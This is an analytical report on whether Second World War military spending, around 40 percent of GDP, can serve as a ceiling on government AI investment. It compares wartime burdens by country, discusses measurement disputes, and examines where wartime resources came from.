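# Second World War military spending as an upper limit on state investment in AI

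## The comparison and how it is used for AI

At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent about 40 percent of its national output on the military, and Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union spent larger shares of theirs. People who write about artificial intelligence (AI) are interested in these figures because there is little direct evidence of how much a state would spend on AI if its leaders believed the country's survival depended on winning a race to build it. Companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the chips and buildings that AI runs on, and the wartime figures offer a basis for guessing how much more a government could spend.

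### What the percentages measure

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything a country produces in a year. The official US definition, which appears in the *Gross Domestic Product* series on FRED, the St. Louis Fed's data service, counts goods and services at market value and includes only what labour and property inside the country produce. Older books often use gross national product or national income instead. These measures are similar to GDP but not identical, so percentages from different books do not always match.

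A country's military burden is its military spending in a year as a percentage of that year's GDP. Its wartime peak is the highest yearly burden it reaches during a war. Economists can value output in current prices, which are those of the year itself, or in constant prices, which are those of one fixed year, so that only quantities change. The two measures can differ a good deal even in peacetime. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that US GDP grew that quarter at an annual rate of 6.2 percent in current prices and 4.3 percent in constant prices. Inflation accounts for most of the difference.

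The comparison uses shares of GDP rather than dollars because the economy is now many times larger than it was during the war. In *World War AI* (2025), Ben Hunt, who writes the financial newsletter Epsilon Theory, estimates that the United States spent $296 billion on the war over about four years, or about $4 trillion in today's money, and that American AI projects will cost at least as much over the next four years. As a share of GDP, however, the AI boom is about a tenth of the war effort at its peak.

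AI capital spending is money spent on chips, data centres and their power supply. It counts as capital because these purchases last for years; Google gives its servers a useful life of six years. Researchers' salaries and electricity bills are not included. Military spending includes soldiers' pay, food and fuel as well as tanks, so the two shares of GDP cover different kinds of spending. Imports also complicate the comparison, because a chip made in Taiwan adds to American AI spending but not to American GDP. A country that buys much of its hardware abroad can spend a given share of GDP on AI without moving that share of its own workers and factories into AI.

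### What the United States spends on AI now

Goldman Sachs expects AI investment in 2026 to total around $1 trillion worldwide and just under $600 billion in the United States. AskFuzz, a site that relays the bank's numbers, gives the American figure as $581 billion, or 1.8 percent of GDP.

Official statistics point to a slightly lower figure. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) calculates that business spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre shells reached 2.5 percent of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026. That includes ordinary computing that firms would have bought anyway. Subtracting the 2009 to 2024 average of 1.3 percent leaves about 1.2 percent of GDP for the boom itself. The research group Epoch AI does a similar subtraction for computers, then adds data-centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. *The AI boom has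 doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP* (Juniewicz, 2026) puts the result at about 0.8 percent of GDP in the first quarter. Some of the gap between the two estimates is probably growth over six months.

Larger figures also circulate, usually from adding up the capital spending of whole companies. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion on capital projects in 2026. That is nearly three times the level of two years ago, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) puts an earlier forecast of $755 billion, which includes Oracle, at 2.4 percent of US GDP. Wachter and Wachter warn that this ratio is approximate, because it compares the companies' worldwide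 spending with the GDP of one country. The totals also include spending on things other than AI. Of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, only $51.1 billion went to its cloud computing arm.

Current AI investment can fairly be put at between 1 and 2 percent of GDP, all of it private money. Klein's series covers business investment, and the company totals come from corporate accounts, so neither includes a data centre that a government department builds for itself. None of these works estimates federal spending on AI separately. A military burden is what a state takes from the economy and spends, while today's AI figure is what investors and companies have chosen to risk. The Council on Competitiveness' *Hyperscalers* (2026) observes that the five big firms' plans came to roughly two-thirds of annual US defence spending, but that comparison gives little indication of how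 much the Treasury could raise.

AI investment of 1.8 percent of GDP is already high for an investment boom. Slok (2026) reports in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast* that the telecoms and fibre buildout of the late 1990s peaked at 1.2 percent, though the housing boom reached 6.6 percent in 2005. AI investment may well go higher without any race between governments. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates in *Financing the AI Buildout* that the data centres planned in the United States would take an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032. Even that is less than a tenth of the American wartime peak of 40 percent. The same share of today's GDP of about $32 trillion would be almost $13 trillion a year, about 22 times what Goldman Sachs expects for AI investment in 2026.

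### The argument in steps

Stated baldly, the argument for a wartime limit goes like this:

1. States have spent about 40 percent of GDP, and sometimes more, when their leaders thought that survival was at stake.
2. A government might come to see AI in the same way, as a *perceived existential race*: a contest that it believes it must win for the state to survive, whether or not the belief is right.
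3. So about 40 percent of GDP is the most that a government would spend on AI.

The two premises above are not enough to support the conclusion. If a country once spent 40 percent, it could spend at least that much, and it might have been able to spend 45. Its spending may have peaked at 40 percent because it needed no more than that to win the war. To treat wartime spending as a ceiling, one has to show that governments wanted to spend more and could not, and that whatever held them back would also limit a government buying chips.

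The next section tests the first premise by measuring how large the wartime shares were. The two sections after that cover where the resources came from and what stopped the share from rising further, and the case for a real ceiling depends on them. The report then covers how governments paid for the war and why people and firms put up with it. If the 40 percent depended on conditions that no longer exist, a modern limit could be much lower. The section on wars and arms races since 1945 examines whether frightened governments still spend on a similar scale, and the one on political conditions covers the premise that a government might treat AI as it would treat a war. The report ends with what a wartime share would buy, since $13 trillion is of limited use if the world can make only $2 trillion worth of chips.

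People who quote the wartime share of GDP may mean that a state *could* spend that much on AI, that it probably *will*, or that it *should*. These claims are easy to confuse. An upper limit is a claim about what is possible, so it can be correct even if nobody expects a country to come near it. A forecast also requires an estimate of how likely a government is to see the race as existential, and how much of the possible sum it would then commit. A recommendation requires a judgement about what the money is for and what people would give up. Someone can consistently believe that the United States could spend 40 percent of GDP on AI, that the chance of it doing so is under one in a hundred, and that it would be a catastrophe.

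The word "ceiling" is also ambiguous. It can mean the most an economy could physically spare or the most a government could get its citizens to accept, and the smaller of these amounts is the actual limit.

### Limits that AI writers have proposed

The published limits are mostly far below 40 percent, because the earlier ones took single projects as their model and not whole wars.

In her 2020 draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much anyone would pay for the computation in one training run, the long calculation that produces a model from data. She assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the GDP of the largest country, and her precedents included the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb). One reader objected that multinational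 companies can draw on the whole world economy, which could raise the cap about fourfold. Cotra replied that she had considered using a share of world output but had then wanted to make the share smaller, because coordination would probably be weaker across the world than within something the size of a nation. She said she was quite unsure about this.

One percent of US GDP is now about $320 billion, and American AI investment in 2026 is nearly double that. This does not break Cotra's cap, because the investment is spread over many companies, pays for running models as well as training them, and buys hardware that will serve for many training runs. Buying the hardware costs much more than renting it for one run. The usual estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was $100 million in rented chip time, while building the cluster of chips cost something like $500 million. Both numbers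 come from *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher.

The other limit from 2020 has held up less well. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) asked when a state might launch a crash programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people in every cognitive domain. They noted that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme each cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP at their peaks, equivalent to about $80 billion a year in 2020. Epoch AI later used similar precedents to estimate how big a national AI project could get. Levin and Maas thought an effort on this scale would be "effectively beyond the means of the private sector". Amazon alone now expects to spend $220 billion in a year, so 0.4 percent of GDP is no longer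 more than a company can spend.

The Manhattan Project was a single weapons programme in a war that took 37 percent of GDP in 1943, by Hunt's figure. The project took 0.4 percent of GDP, about a hundredth of the war effort. If an AI race is like the race for the bomb, 0.4 percent is the natural precedent, since nearly all of the roughly 40 percent spent on the war went to other things, such as armies, ships and food. Applying the full wartime share to AI assumes that AI would replace most of the rest of the war effort, which has no precedent in the 1940s.

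Levin and Maas also make an argument that counts against any limit expressed in money. They write that if the United States had spent 40 percent of its GDP on nuclear physics in 1932, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935. The science was too immature for anyone to know where to send the money. A larger budget speeds up progress much only once researchers have broken a problem into parts that many teams can work on at once, a stage Levin and Maas call the "runway". They took the low spending of 2020 as a sign that AI had not reached it, since rich technology companies would surely have been investing far more if someone could make a convincing case that AGI was close. Investment is now heavy, which by the same test suggests that AI has reached the runway, but it shows only what investors believe, and they can be wrong.

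Aschenbrenner introduced war finance into the discussion. He expected AI investment to reach $1 trillion a year by 2027, about 3 percent of US GDP, and used historical and current comparisons to show that this was less outlandish than it sounded. He cited the British railway boom of the 1840s, which cost about 40 percent of a year's GDP over a decade, and China, which invests more than 40 percent of its GDP every year. He also cited the Second World War, when Britain and Japan borrowed more than 100 percent of their GDP and the United States borrowed more than 60 percent, which he equated to over $17 trillion today.

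These percentages measure government borrowing, so they are not comparable with military burdens. Borrowing leaves out everything that governments paid for with taxes. It is also added up over the whole war, while a burden covers one year, so 60 percent of GDP over four years is 15 percent a year. Aschenbrenner uses the comparison only to argue that a trillion dollars of AI investment should not be dismissed, never as a ceiling. He was right about that, and early. His table put world AI investment in 2026 at about $500 billion, half of what Goldman Sachs now expects. The same table reaches $8 trillion in 2030, which would be a quarter of today's US GDP, although the spending is the whole world's. But *Situational Awareness* also urges the United States to build, and it mixes claims about what is possible, what should happen and what will happen. It says, for example, that the shortage of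 electricity "can, must, and will be solved".

As a warning, Hunt compares US military spending in 1943, which was 37 percent of GDP, with planned AI spending of $4 trillion to $5 trillion, which he puts at "only" about 15 percent. The AI figure divides four years of spending by one year of GDP, so it makes the buildout look about four times as large relative to the war economy as it is. Spread over the four years, AI spending is between 3 and 4 percent of GDP a year. Calculated Hunt's way, US spending on the war would be well over 100 percent of GDP, which was only about $200 billion in 1943.

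The correction doesn't undermine Hunt's main point, which is more about politics than size. He denies that there is an AI arms race with China. He thinks the industry needs people to believe in one so that they will accept more expensive credit and electricity and let the government put in hundreds of billions of dollars. If he is right, those who want the money can partly create the belief that survival is at stake, and a government could come to hold that belief without facing much of a threat. He also doubts that the public would benefit as it did in the 1940s, when war production created an enormous number of jobs, because he expects the AI buildout to create no net new ones.

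## How large the wartime shares were

In *The economics of World War II* (1998), the economic historian Mark Harrison compiled the yearly military burdens of six countries. His figures below are at current prices, except the Soviet Union's, which are at 1937 prices.

| Military outlays, percent of national income | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Largest two-year rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
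| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 | 31 (1941–43) |
| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 38 (1939–41) |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | – | 29 (1939–41) |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 | 43 (1942–44) |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – | 15 (1939–41) |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 | 44 (1940–42) |

Britain, Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union all spent well above the American share. Germany was already spending 23 percent in 1939, and Harrison thinks its share probably reached three quarters in 1944, although the accounts for that year are unreliable. Japan reached 76 percent in a last-ditch effort, up from 43 percent the year before, and its economy collapsed soon afterwards.

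Italy is the exception. Its burden peaked at 23 percent, roughly where Germany and Japan began, and then slipped as the war turned against it and the front line moved onto its own soil. The first premise of the argument for a wartime limit is that states spend about 40 percent or more when their leaders think survival is at stake. That holds for five of these six countries, but in Italy the threat alone was not enough to raise spending to that level.

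The countries' figures are not fully comparable. Harrison divides by GNP for the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union, by GDP for Italy and Japan, and by net national expenditure for Britain. Net measures subtract the year's wear on buildings and machines, so they are smaller than gross ones and produce larger percentages. An earlier article, Harrison (1988), *Resource mobilization for World War II*, uses the same measure for four of the countries, dividing reported military spending by net national product at factor cost. This measure also excludes sales taxes. On this basis, the peaks are 54 percent for the United States, 57 for Britain, and 76 for both Germany and the Soviet Union, so Britain's lead over the United States shrinks from 13 percentage points to 3.

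Much of the evidence for historians' earlier view that Britain had mobilized far more heavily than the United States came from inconsistent measurements. B. A. Carroll's *Design for Total War* put the military share of national product at 64 percent for Britain in 1942, compared with an American peak of 42 percent. Harrison found that Carroll had divided British spending by net product and American spending by gross product. Carroll had also counted repayments of prewar defence loans as British war spending and compared fiscal-year spending with calendar-year output. Even the corrected figures count American supplies to the Allies twice, once as American spending and once as spending by the recipient.

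### How fast the shares rose

In 1940 the United States spent about 2 percent of its output on the military, close to the share it now spends on AI. In 1943 it spent 42 percent. The share rose fastest from 1941 to 1943, by 31 percentage points at current prices and 32 at constant prices. In today's $32 trillion economy, the same rise would add about $10 trillion a year to spending.

The Soviet Union's military share rose faster still, by 44 percentage points in two years, 33 of them between 1941 and 1942. Britain's rose 29 points in its first full year of war. Germany's took two years to rise by the same amount, but Germany had begun rearming long before and started from a higher share.

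A share can also rise because output is falling, which makes the Soviet jump look larger than it was. Harrison estimates that Soviet GDP fell by about a third between 1940 and 1942. His shares and GDP figures together imply that military spending in 1942 was about 2.4 times its 1940 level, or about 40 percent of 1940 GDP. The other 21 points of the 61 percent share in 1942 come from the loss of output after the German invasion.

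For the United States, the same calculation gives the opposite result. American output grew by more than half between 1940 and 1944, so military spending of about 45 percent of output in 1944, at constant prices, equalled roughly 72 percent of 1940 output. Applying the wartime share to today's GDP therefore leaves out the growth that came with it. Whether a modern economy could grow in that way depends on how much slack it has.

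Weapons output rose even faster than the shares. Raymond Goldsmith, a former economist at the US War Production Board, valued American combat munitions at $4.5 billion in 1941 and $38 billion in 1943, both at 1944 prices.

### Why sources disagree about the United States

Published figures for the American peak run from about 37 to about 45 percent, and some definitions give more. They differ because people use different numerators and denominators, not because anyone has miscounted, as the 1944 figures below show. The budget figure is from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Historical Tables*, the figure for federal purchases from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*, and the others from Harrison's book and article.

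| Spending in 1944 | Divided by | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Defence outlays in the federal budget, July 1943 to June 1944 | GDP | 37.8 |
| War outlays at 1939 prices | GNP | 39.9 |
| War outlays at current prices | GNP | 41.9 |
| All federal purchases at current prices | GDP | 44.6 |
| War outlays at 1958 prices | GNP | 45 |
| War outlays minus net exports, current prices | Net national product | 47 |
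| War outlays at current prices | Net national product | 54 |

The budget figure is the lowest partly because the defence heading leaves out some costs of the war. Federal spending on transportation, for example, rose from $392 million in 1940 to $3.9 billion in 1944, presumably because of the war. Counting this spending as defence would add nearly 2 points. The national accounts also count the year's wear on government ships, aircraft and buildings as spending, which a cash budget leaves out, but their 44.6 percent includes a small amount of civilian spending. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) gives a figure of more than 40 percent for defence alone in both 1943 and 1944.

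The shares also depend on whether a source uses fiscal or calendar years. Before 1977 the federal fiscal year ran from July to June, according to the *Introduction to the Historical Tables* in the budget for fiscal 2025. This makes little difference for 1944, because the budget share was nearly flat, at 37.0 percent in fiscal 1943 and 37.5 percent in fiscal 1945. The gap is much larger for 1942, with a budget share of 17.8 percent for the fiscal year and Harrison's share of 31 percent for the calendar year, because fiscal 1942 began five months before the attack on Pearl Harbor. The choice of year therefore affects any measure of how fast the country mobilized.

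Statisticians also keep revising the GDP of the 1940s. The fiscal 1992 edition of the *Historical Tables* puts total federal outlays in 1944 at 45.2 percent of national output, the fiscal 2009 edition at 43.6 percent and the fiscal 2025 edition at 42.7 percent, for the same dollars of spending. Defence was 86.7 percent of those outlays, so its share of output has fallen from about 39 percent to about 37 percent.

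Using GNP rather than GDP makes almost no difference here. Unlike GDP, GNP includes what a country's residents earn abroad, and among the four countries in Harrison's article only Britain earned enough overseas to affect the result. Using net rather than gross product matters far more. For the United States, depreciation and sales taxes together came to more than a fifth of GNP, and subtracting them raises the military share from 42 percent to 54 percent.

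Using constant prices can raise or lower the share, depending on the base year. War outlays in 1944 were 39.9 percent of GNP at 1939 prices and 45 percent at 1958 prices, with the current-price figure in between. This is probably because military goods became more expensive relative to everything else, so a later base year gives them more weight. The price indexes in *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2001, Historical Tables*, fit this explanation, with defence prices rising by 54 percent between fiscal 1940 and fiscal 1942 while prices in the whole economy rose by 12 percent.

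For most purposes the best single figure is 42 percent of GNP at current prices. It covers only war spending, over a calendar year, and has the same kind of denominator as the GDP shares that people quote for AI. The budget figure of 37 or 38 percent is fine except for comparisons with another country's national accounts.

### What a tank is worth

All of these ratios depend on prices, and wartime prices are unusual for both weapons and civilian goods. The government is the only large buyer of tanks and negotiates their price with the manufacturer, and it also caps the price of bread.

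Price caps can distort the measured military share of output in opposite directions. At current prices, caps make civilian output look smaller than it would at the prices people were willing to pay, so the military share looks larger. At constant prices, the military share tends to look too small. Shops get around the caps by selling worse goods, dropping discounts or adding useless features that put a product in a higher price bracket, and some trade moves to the black market. Official price indexes miss much of this, so dividing civilian spending by them overstates civilian output.

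During the war, the economist Simon Kuznets tried to measure how much official figures overstated civilian consumption. In *National Product, War and Prewar* (1944), he compared the official estimate of food consumption with the quantities that reached civilians, and estimated that real food consumption in the first half of 1943 was 9 percent below the official figure. He thought the official figure for clothing and shoes was about 15 percent too high.

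Weapons were harder to value at 1939 prices because many of the models of 1943 had not existed in 1939. Kuznets also thought that comparing the price of a machine gun with the price of pastry meant little, because no shopper chooses between them. But the same kinds of labour and capital go into both, so he valued war goods by the resources used to make them. He estimated how much the pay of workers and owners in the war industries had risen since 1939, and used the result to value those resources at 1939 rates. By this measure the war took 42.9 percent of GNP in the first half of 1943.

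To estimate the output of finished weapons from the resources used, Kuznets needed to know how efficiently the war plants used them. He had little evidence, so he tried three assumptions. If the plants were 80 percent as efficient as similar industries in 1939, war goods made up 38.2 percent of GNP. At 105 percent efficiency the share was 43.0 percent, and at 130 percent it was 47.1 percent. With no allowance for differences in efficiency, it was 50.9 percent. Kuznets preferred the first assumption because the war plants were using labour and materials lavishly by peacetime standards.

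Estimates for the same half-year range from 38 to 51 percent, a wider gap than the one between the budget office and the national accounts. The 38 percent figure is the better measure of how much weaponry the country got. The 43 percent figure is more useful as a limit on AI spending, because that limit depends on how much labour and material a state can divert from other uses, and wasted labour has still been diverted.

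Higgs makes a more radical objection in *Wartime Prosperity*, arguing that the wartime United States was a command economy, which economists cannot readily compare with the economy before or after. If that is right, these percentages are not meaningful to two decimal places, and perhaps not even to one. Counting workers, however, provides a rough check that does not depend on prices. By 1943, according to Harrison, 35 percent of the American working population was in uniform or in the group of industries, such as armaments, shipbuilding and chemicals, that mainly supplied the war. The figure was 45 percent in Britain and 54 percent in the Soviet Union. These shares are lower than the spending shares, but the countries rank in the same order and the scale is similar.

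In the Soviet Union, weapons became cheaper during the war and food became much more expensive, so the burden was far lower at current prices than at prewar prices. Suppose a country produces 60 units of war goods and 40 of civilian goods, measured at prewar prices, which is a burden of 60 percent. If weapons then become a third cheaper and civilian goods double in price, the same quantities are worth 40 and 80, and the burden drops to 33 percent.

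Both figures are valid, since current prices reflect how scarce food had become relative to weapons. But a limit on what a state can divert depends more on quantities, which is a good reason to use the constant-price figure of 61 percent for the Soviet Union. In Harrison's table, the choice of prices makes little difference for the United States or Germany, and he infers that the same is true of Britain. There is no information on this for Japan or Italy, so Japan's 76 percent could be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

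A government in an AI race would face the same difficulty. If it bid up the price of chips, its AI spending would rise as a share of GDP even if factories delivered no more chips.

### What the money bought

Kuznets divided American war outlays into munitions, construction and a remainder that he called nonmunitions. Munitions were aircraft, guns, ammunition and ships, including merchant ships. Construction covered barracks, depots, airfields, and government-funded war plants and war housing. Nonmunitions were mostly military pay, the wages of civilians in war agencies, and food, clothing and travel for the troops, but also included farm goods sent to allies.

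War spending can be roughly split using Kuznets's figures, because his three efficiency assumptions change the value of munitions and construction but not of the rest. In the first half of 1943, munitions and construction took about $39 billion of the $51 billion of resources that went to the war, or about three quarters, at annual rates and 1939 prices. Kuznets charged $2.1 billion of depreciation on war construction, at 10 percent of the total built so far. This implies that the government had built about $21 billion of it, or about a fifth of all its war outlays from 1939 to the middle of 1943. Munitions were therefore somewhat more than half of the total, and the pay and upkeep of people about a quarter.

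US munitions spending fell relative to military pay as the armed forces grew from about 4 million people in 1942 to 11.4 million in 1944. Harrison calculates that the United States spent 3.9 times as much on munitions as on pay in 1942, 2.4 times as much in 1944 and 1.8 times as much in 1945. Germany spent slightly less on munitions than on pay in 1942, so its burden of 64 percent bought a good deal less equipment than one would expect from that figure.

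Most of this spending was investment on the broadest definition. *The Budget for Fiscal Year 2008, Historical Tables* puts defence spending on physical capital at 30.3 percent of GDP in fiscal 1943, 28.5 percent in 1944 and 25.4 percent in 1945. The 1944 figure was three quarters of all defence outlays. The national accounts use a narrower definition. The series in DBnomics' *National defense (line 3)* shows gross defence investment of $38.1 billion in 1943, about 19 percent of GDP, and $36.8 billion in 1944, about 16 or 17 percent. Much of the difference is probably ammunition and other goods that the forces used up quickly.

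Even the narrow figure overstates the wartime spending that is comparable to investment in AI. A bomber can last for years, so accountants can count it as investment, but it produces nothing that anyone can sell. A data centre is more like the factory that made the bomber, and such factories were only part of the fifth that went to construction.

Still, military investment is the fairer comparison for AI capital spending, which excludes salaries and running costs. The American precedent for investment is between 16 and 30 percent of GDP, or roughly $5 trillion to $10 trillion a year today, compared with almost $13 trillion for the full 40 percent.

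## Where the resources came from

A country can use only what it produces and what it gets from abroad. Economists write this as an identity, an equation that holds by definition:

output + net imports = consumption + investment + civil government + war

If war takes more, then output or net imports (imports minus exports) must rise, or consumption, civilian investment or non-war government spending must fall. Borrowing from a country's own citizens doesn't appear in the equation, because a war bond lets the government buy steel but doesn't produce any. Taxes and bonds determine who gives up resources, which the section on how governments paid for the war covers.

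The mix of sources matters for AI because some are harder to draw on again than others. A country with idle workers can build an army mostly by raising output, while one at full employment has to divert resources from other uses.

Multiplying Harrison's GDP estimates by his military shares gives a rough split between military and non-military output for three countries. The table runs from the year before each country's main war effort to a year at or near its peak.

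| Change, billions of dollars at 1990 prices | Output | War | Everything else | Everything else, percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1940–44 | +556 | +656 | −100 | −11 |
| Britain, 1939–43 | +74 | +156 | −82 | −33 |
| Soviet Union, 1940–42 | −143 | +96 | −239 | −69 |

"Everything else" is output minus war spending. It leaves out net imports, so it overstates what civilians lost in Britain and the Soviet Union, which both received a lot from abroad. The British figure is also slightly too large because Harrison's British shares are percentages of net output, which is smaller than gross output.

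### The American expansion

Higher output covered about 85 percent of the increase in American war spending between 1940 and 1944, or about 95 percent counting from 1939. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* (Losman, Kyriakopoulos and Ahalt) gives the usual account, in which nearly all the war output came from economic growth and a drop in civilian investment. Its GNP series, at 1982 prices, rises by 93 percent from 1939 to 1944, while Harrison's GDP series rises by 73 percent. The gap probably comes from the choice of base year for prices.

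The source of the resources changed partway through the period, which the overall average doesn't show. Until 1941 the economy was still recovering from the Depression, so civilians and the military could both have more. From 1941 to 1943, when the military share rose fastest, economic growth covered only about 63 percent of the extra war spending. The rest came out of civilian uses, which shrank by 18 percent in those two years.

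Most of that cut was in private investment, which fell in the official accounts from about 14 percent of GDP in 1941 to about 3 percent in 1943. An order of April 1942 restricted nonessential construction, and other orders reserved materials such as chrome for defence products. Factories that had supplied civilians also switched to military goods. Losman and colleagues mention a refrigerator manufacturer that began making machine guns and a maker of burial vaults that began making 100-pound bombs.

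Output of some goods grew faster than it ever has in peacetime. By 1944 the United States was making 28 times as many aircraft as in 1939, by the Federal Reserve's index, and 17 times as many ships. But steel output only doubled, and clothing output fell by 5 percent even though the armed forces needed millions of uniforms. Much of the expansion therefore came from moving steel, machines and people to new uses.

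### How much of the growth was slack

Unemployment was still around 17 percent at the end of the 1930s and had almost disappeared by 1944, but putting the unemployed to work can account for only a minority of the growth in output. Cutting unemployment from 17 percent to about 1 percent raises employment by 19 percent. If each of the new workers had produced as much as the average person already in work, output would have risen by 19 percent too. It actually rose by 73 to 93 percent.

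Even 19 percent may be too high. The official count treated people in government relief jobs as unemployed, although they were building roads and schools. In 1976, the economist Michael Darby counted them as employed and got an unemployment rate of about 11 percent for 1939.

Losman and colleagues attribute the rest of the growth to several simultaneous changes. Women entered paid work in record numbers, labour moved from farming into industry, and productivity per worker increased. The government paid for new plants that private firms then ran, and by one estimate its investment raised the country's productive capacity by as much as 50 percent. People also worked longer hours, and the average week in manufacturing rose from about 38 hours in 1940 to about 45 in 1944. The armed forces also drafted millions of people, whose pay counts as output.

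In *The End of the Great Depression 1939–41* (2010), Robert Gordon and Robert Krenn examined when the US economy ran out of slack by estimating the fiscal multiplier, the rise in GDP for each extra dollar of government spending. A multiplier above 1 means that civilians also gain from the spending, and one below 1 means that they give something up. Gordon and Krenn got about 1.8 using data up to the middle of 1941, but only about 0.9 using data up to the end of that year. They explain that industries making steel, machine tools and other key inputs had reached capacity, even though many people were still looking for work. The United States thus hit its first serious limits before Pearl Harbor, when the military was taking 11 percent of output.

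The unemployment rate can be a poor guide to spare capacity, because an economy can have idle workers and still lack what the government most wants to buy.

Productivity is the other disputed source of growth. Wartime gains are popularly attributed to learning by doing, because shipyards and aircraft plants needed far fewer hours per ship or plane once they had built a few hundred. Alexander Field accepts those cases but argues in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022) that manufacturing as a whole became less efficient, as measured by total factor productivity (output relative to all the labour and capital used). Firms were making unfamiliar products with inexperienced workers, losing time to shortages, and hoarding materials in case of more shortages. Field's finding is compatible with higher output per worker, since a worker with more machines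 and a longer week can produce more even while efficiency is falling. It also fits Kuznets's view that the war plants were wasteful by peacetime standards.

If Field is right, the American boom came mainly from using more people, hours and machines. A rapid switch into AI today could cause the same early problems, with chip plants and data centres competing for electricians who have never worked on either.

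### Whether Americans lived better or worse

Most accounts say that American consumption did not fall during the war. Losman and colleagues write that inflation-adjusted consumption rose every year from 1942 to 1954, despite shortages of particular goods. If so, the United States fought the largest war in its history without reducing civilian consumption, and 40 percent looks easy for a modern state to reach.

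Robert Higgs thinks the adjustment for inflation is wrong, because official price indexes missed the decline in quality and the black-market sales that came with price caps. He used an index that Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz had corrected for these hidden price increases. By that measure, consumption per person fell by more than 6 percent between 1941 and 1943. It was still below its 1941 level in 1945, then jumped in 1946.

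Higgs also objects to treating the end of unemployment as a gain in welfare. The armed forces grew by about 11 million people, more than the roughly 8 million who were unemployed in 1940, and many of the recruits were drafted. Civilians worked longer hours, crowded into housing near war plants and could not buy a new car at any price. All of this made life worse without lowering measured consumption by much.

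Other economic historians have moved partway towards Higgs's view. Broadberry and Harrison's *The Economics of the Second World War* summarizes work by Price Fishback, who finds that output and employment grew but consumption did not. He puts the multiplier on military spending below 1 and concludes that the spending crowded out private consumption and investment.

The identity gives a rough check on both sides. In Harrison's series, nonmilitary output fell by 18 percent from 1941 to 1943. Without private investment, which collapsed, the fall was about 8 percent for consumption and civil government together. With the same military shares and investment figures, the 1982-price series that Losman and colleagues use gives a rise of about 1 percent instead. So much of the disagreement comes from which year's prices are used, even before considering hidden inflation.

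Whether consumption per person fell also depends on who counts as a consumer. The military fed and clothed 11.4 million people in 1944, about 8 percent of the population, and the accounts record their food and clothing as war spending. Dividing civilian consumption by the number of civilians instead of the whole population raises the figure by about 9 percent, enough to cancel the decline that Higgs found.

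Higgs's argument about prices is the stronger one, since the distortions he describes all bias the figures in the same direction and Kuznets had found the same bias in food and clothing during the war. But even on Higgs's figures, consumption fell only modestly. The United States never had to find out how far it could cut civilian consumption, so its record is weak evidence of what Americans would tolerate without economic growth to ease the burden.

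### Britain and the Soviet Union

Britain had less spare capacity and less room to grow. Its output rose by 26 percent between 1939 and 1943, which covered roughly half of the increase in war spending. The rest came from civilian uses and from abroad. By the usual estimate, real consumer spending fell by about 15 percent from its prewar level, and investment unconnected with the war nearly stopped. Britain also moved workers from export industries into weapons production, and by 1943 its exports had fallen to less than a third of their prewar volume.

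The Soviet Union had no growth to draw on, because the German invasion took away a third of its economy. War spending still rose by $96 billion at 1990 prices between 1940 and 1942, while the rest of the economy shrank by 69 percent. About 84 million of the country's nearly 190 million people had lived in the territory it lost. If all of them had stayed behind, civilian output per person in the unoccupied area would have fallen by about 44 percent. Many fled east, so the real drop was probably closer to half.

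That half includes investment as well as consumption, but much of it came out of food. The Soviet Union was the only warring power to suffer mass starvation, according to Broadberry and Harrison. Harrison credits its survival to coercion, leadership, national feeling, central planning and a food collection system that stopped farmers from withholding supplies from the towns. A government could not choose the Soviet share of 61 percent in the way that the United States chose 42 percent.

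### Resources from abroad

Under the Lend-Lease programme, the United States supplied its allies with weapons, food and machinery without asking for payment at the time. These supplies were worth about $50 billion, of which some $31 billion went to Britain and its empire and $11 billion to the Soviet Union. American war outlays in 1944 came to 54 percent of net national product, but only 47 percent after subtracting net exports. So about an eighth of American war spending paid for goods that other countries used.

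Allied supplies raised the recipients' military share without taking anything from their own civilians. These supplies came to roughly a tenth of Soviet output in both 1943 and 1944. Harrison gives this aid as one reason the Soviet Union could sustain its peak for longer than Germany or Japan. He describes the Allied war effort as economically integrated, with the Americans contributing machinery and the Soviets doing most of the fighting, whereas each Axis power relied on its own empire.

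Britain was already importing on a large scale before Lend-Lease began in 1941. The historian David Edgerton argues in a chapter of Broadberry and Harrison's book that it could do so because it was rich and controlled the sea. Over the whole war it sold about £1.1 billion of its overseas investments, which it could not sell again, and ran up nearly £3 billion in new debts to other countries, many of them in the empire. It ended the war owing far more abroad than it could readily pay.

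Germany took by force between 30 and 40 percent of the wartime output of France, the Netherlands and Norway, and a similar proportion from the industrial region of Bohemia and Moravia. In 1943 the output taken from France alone was equivalent to 8 to 10 percent of Germany's GDP.

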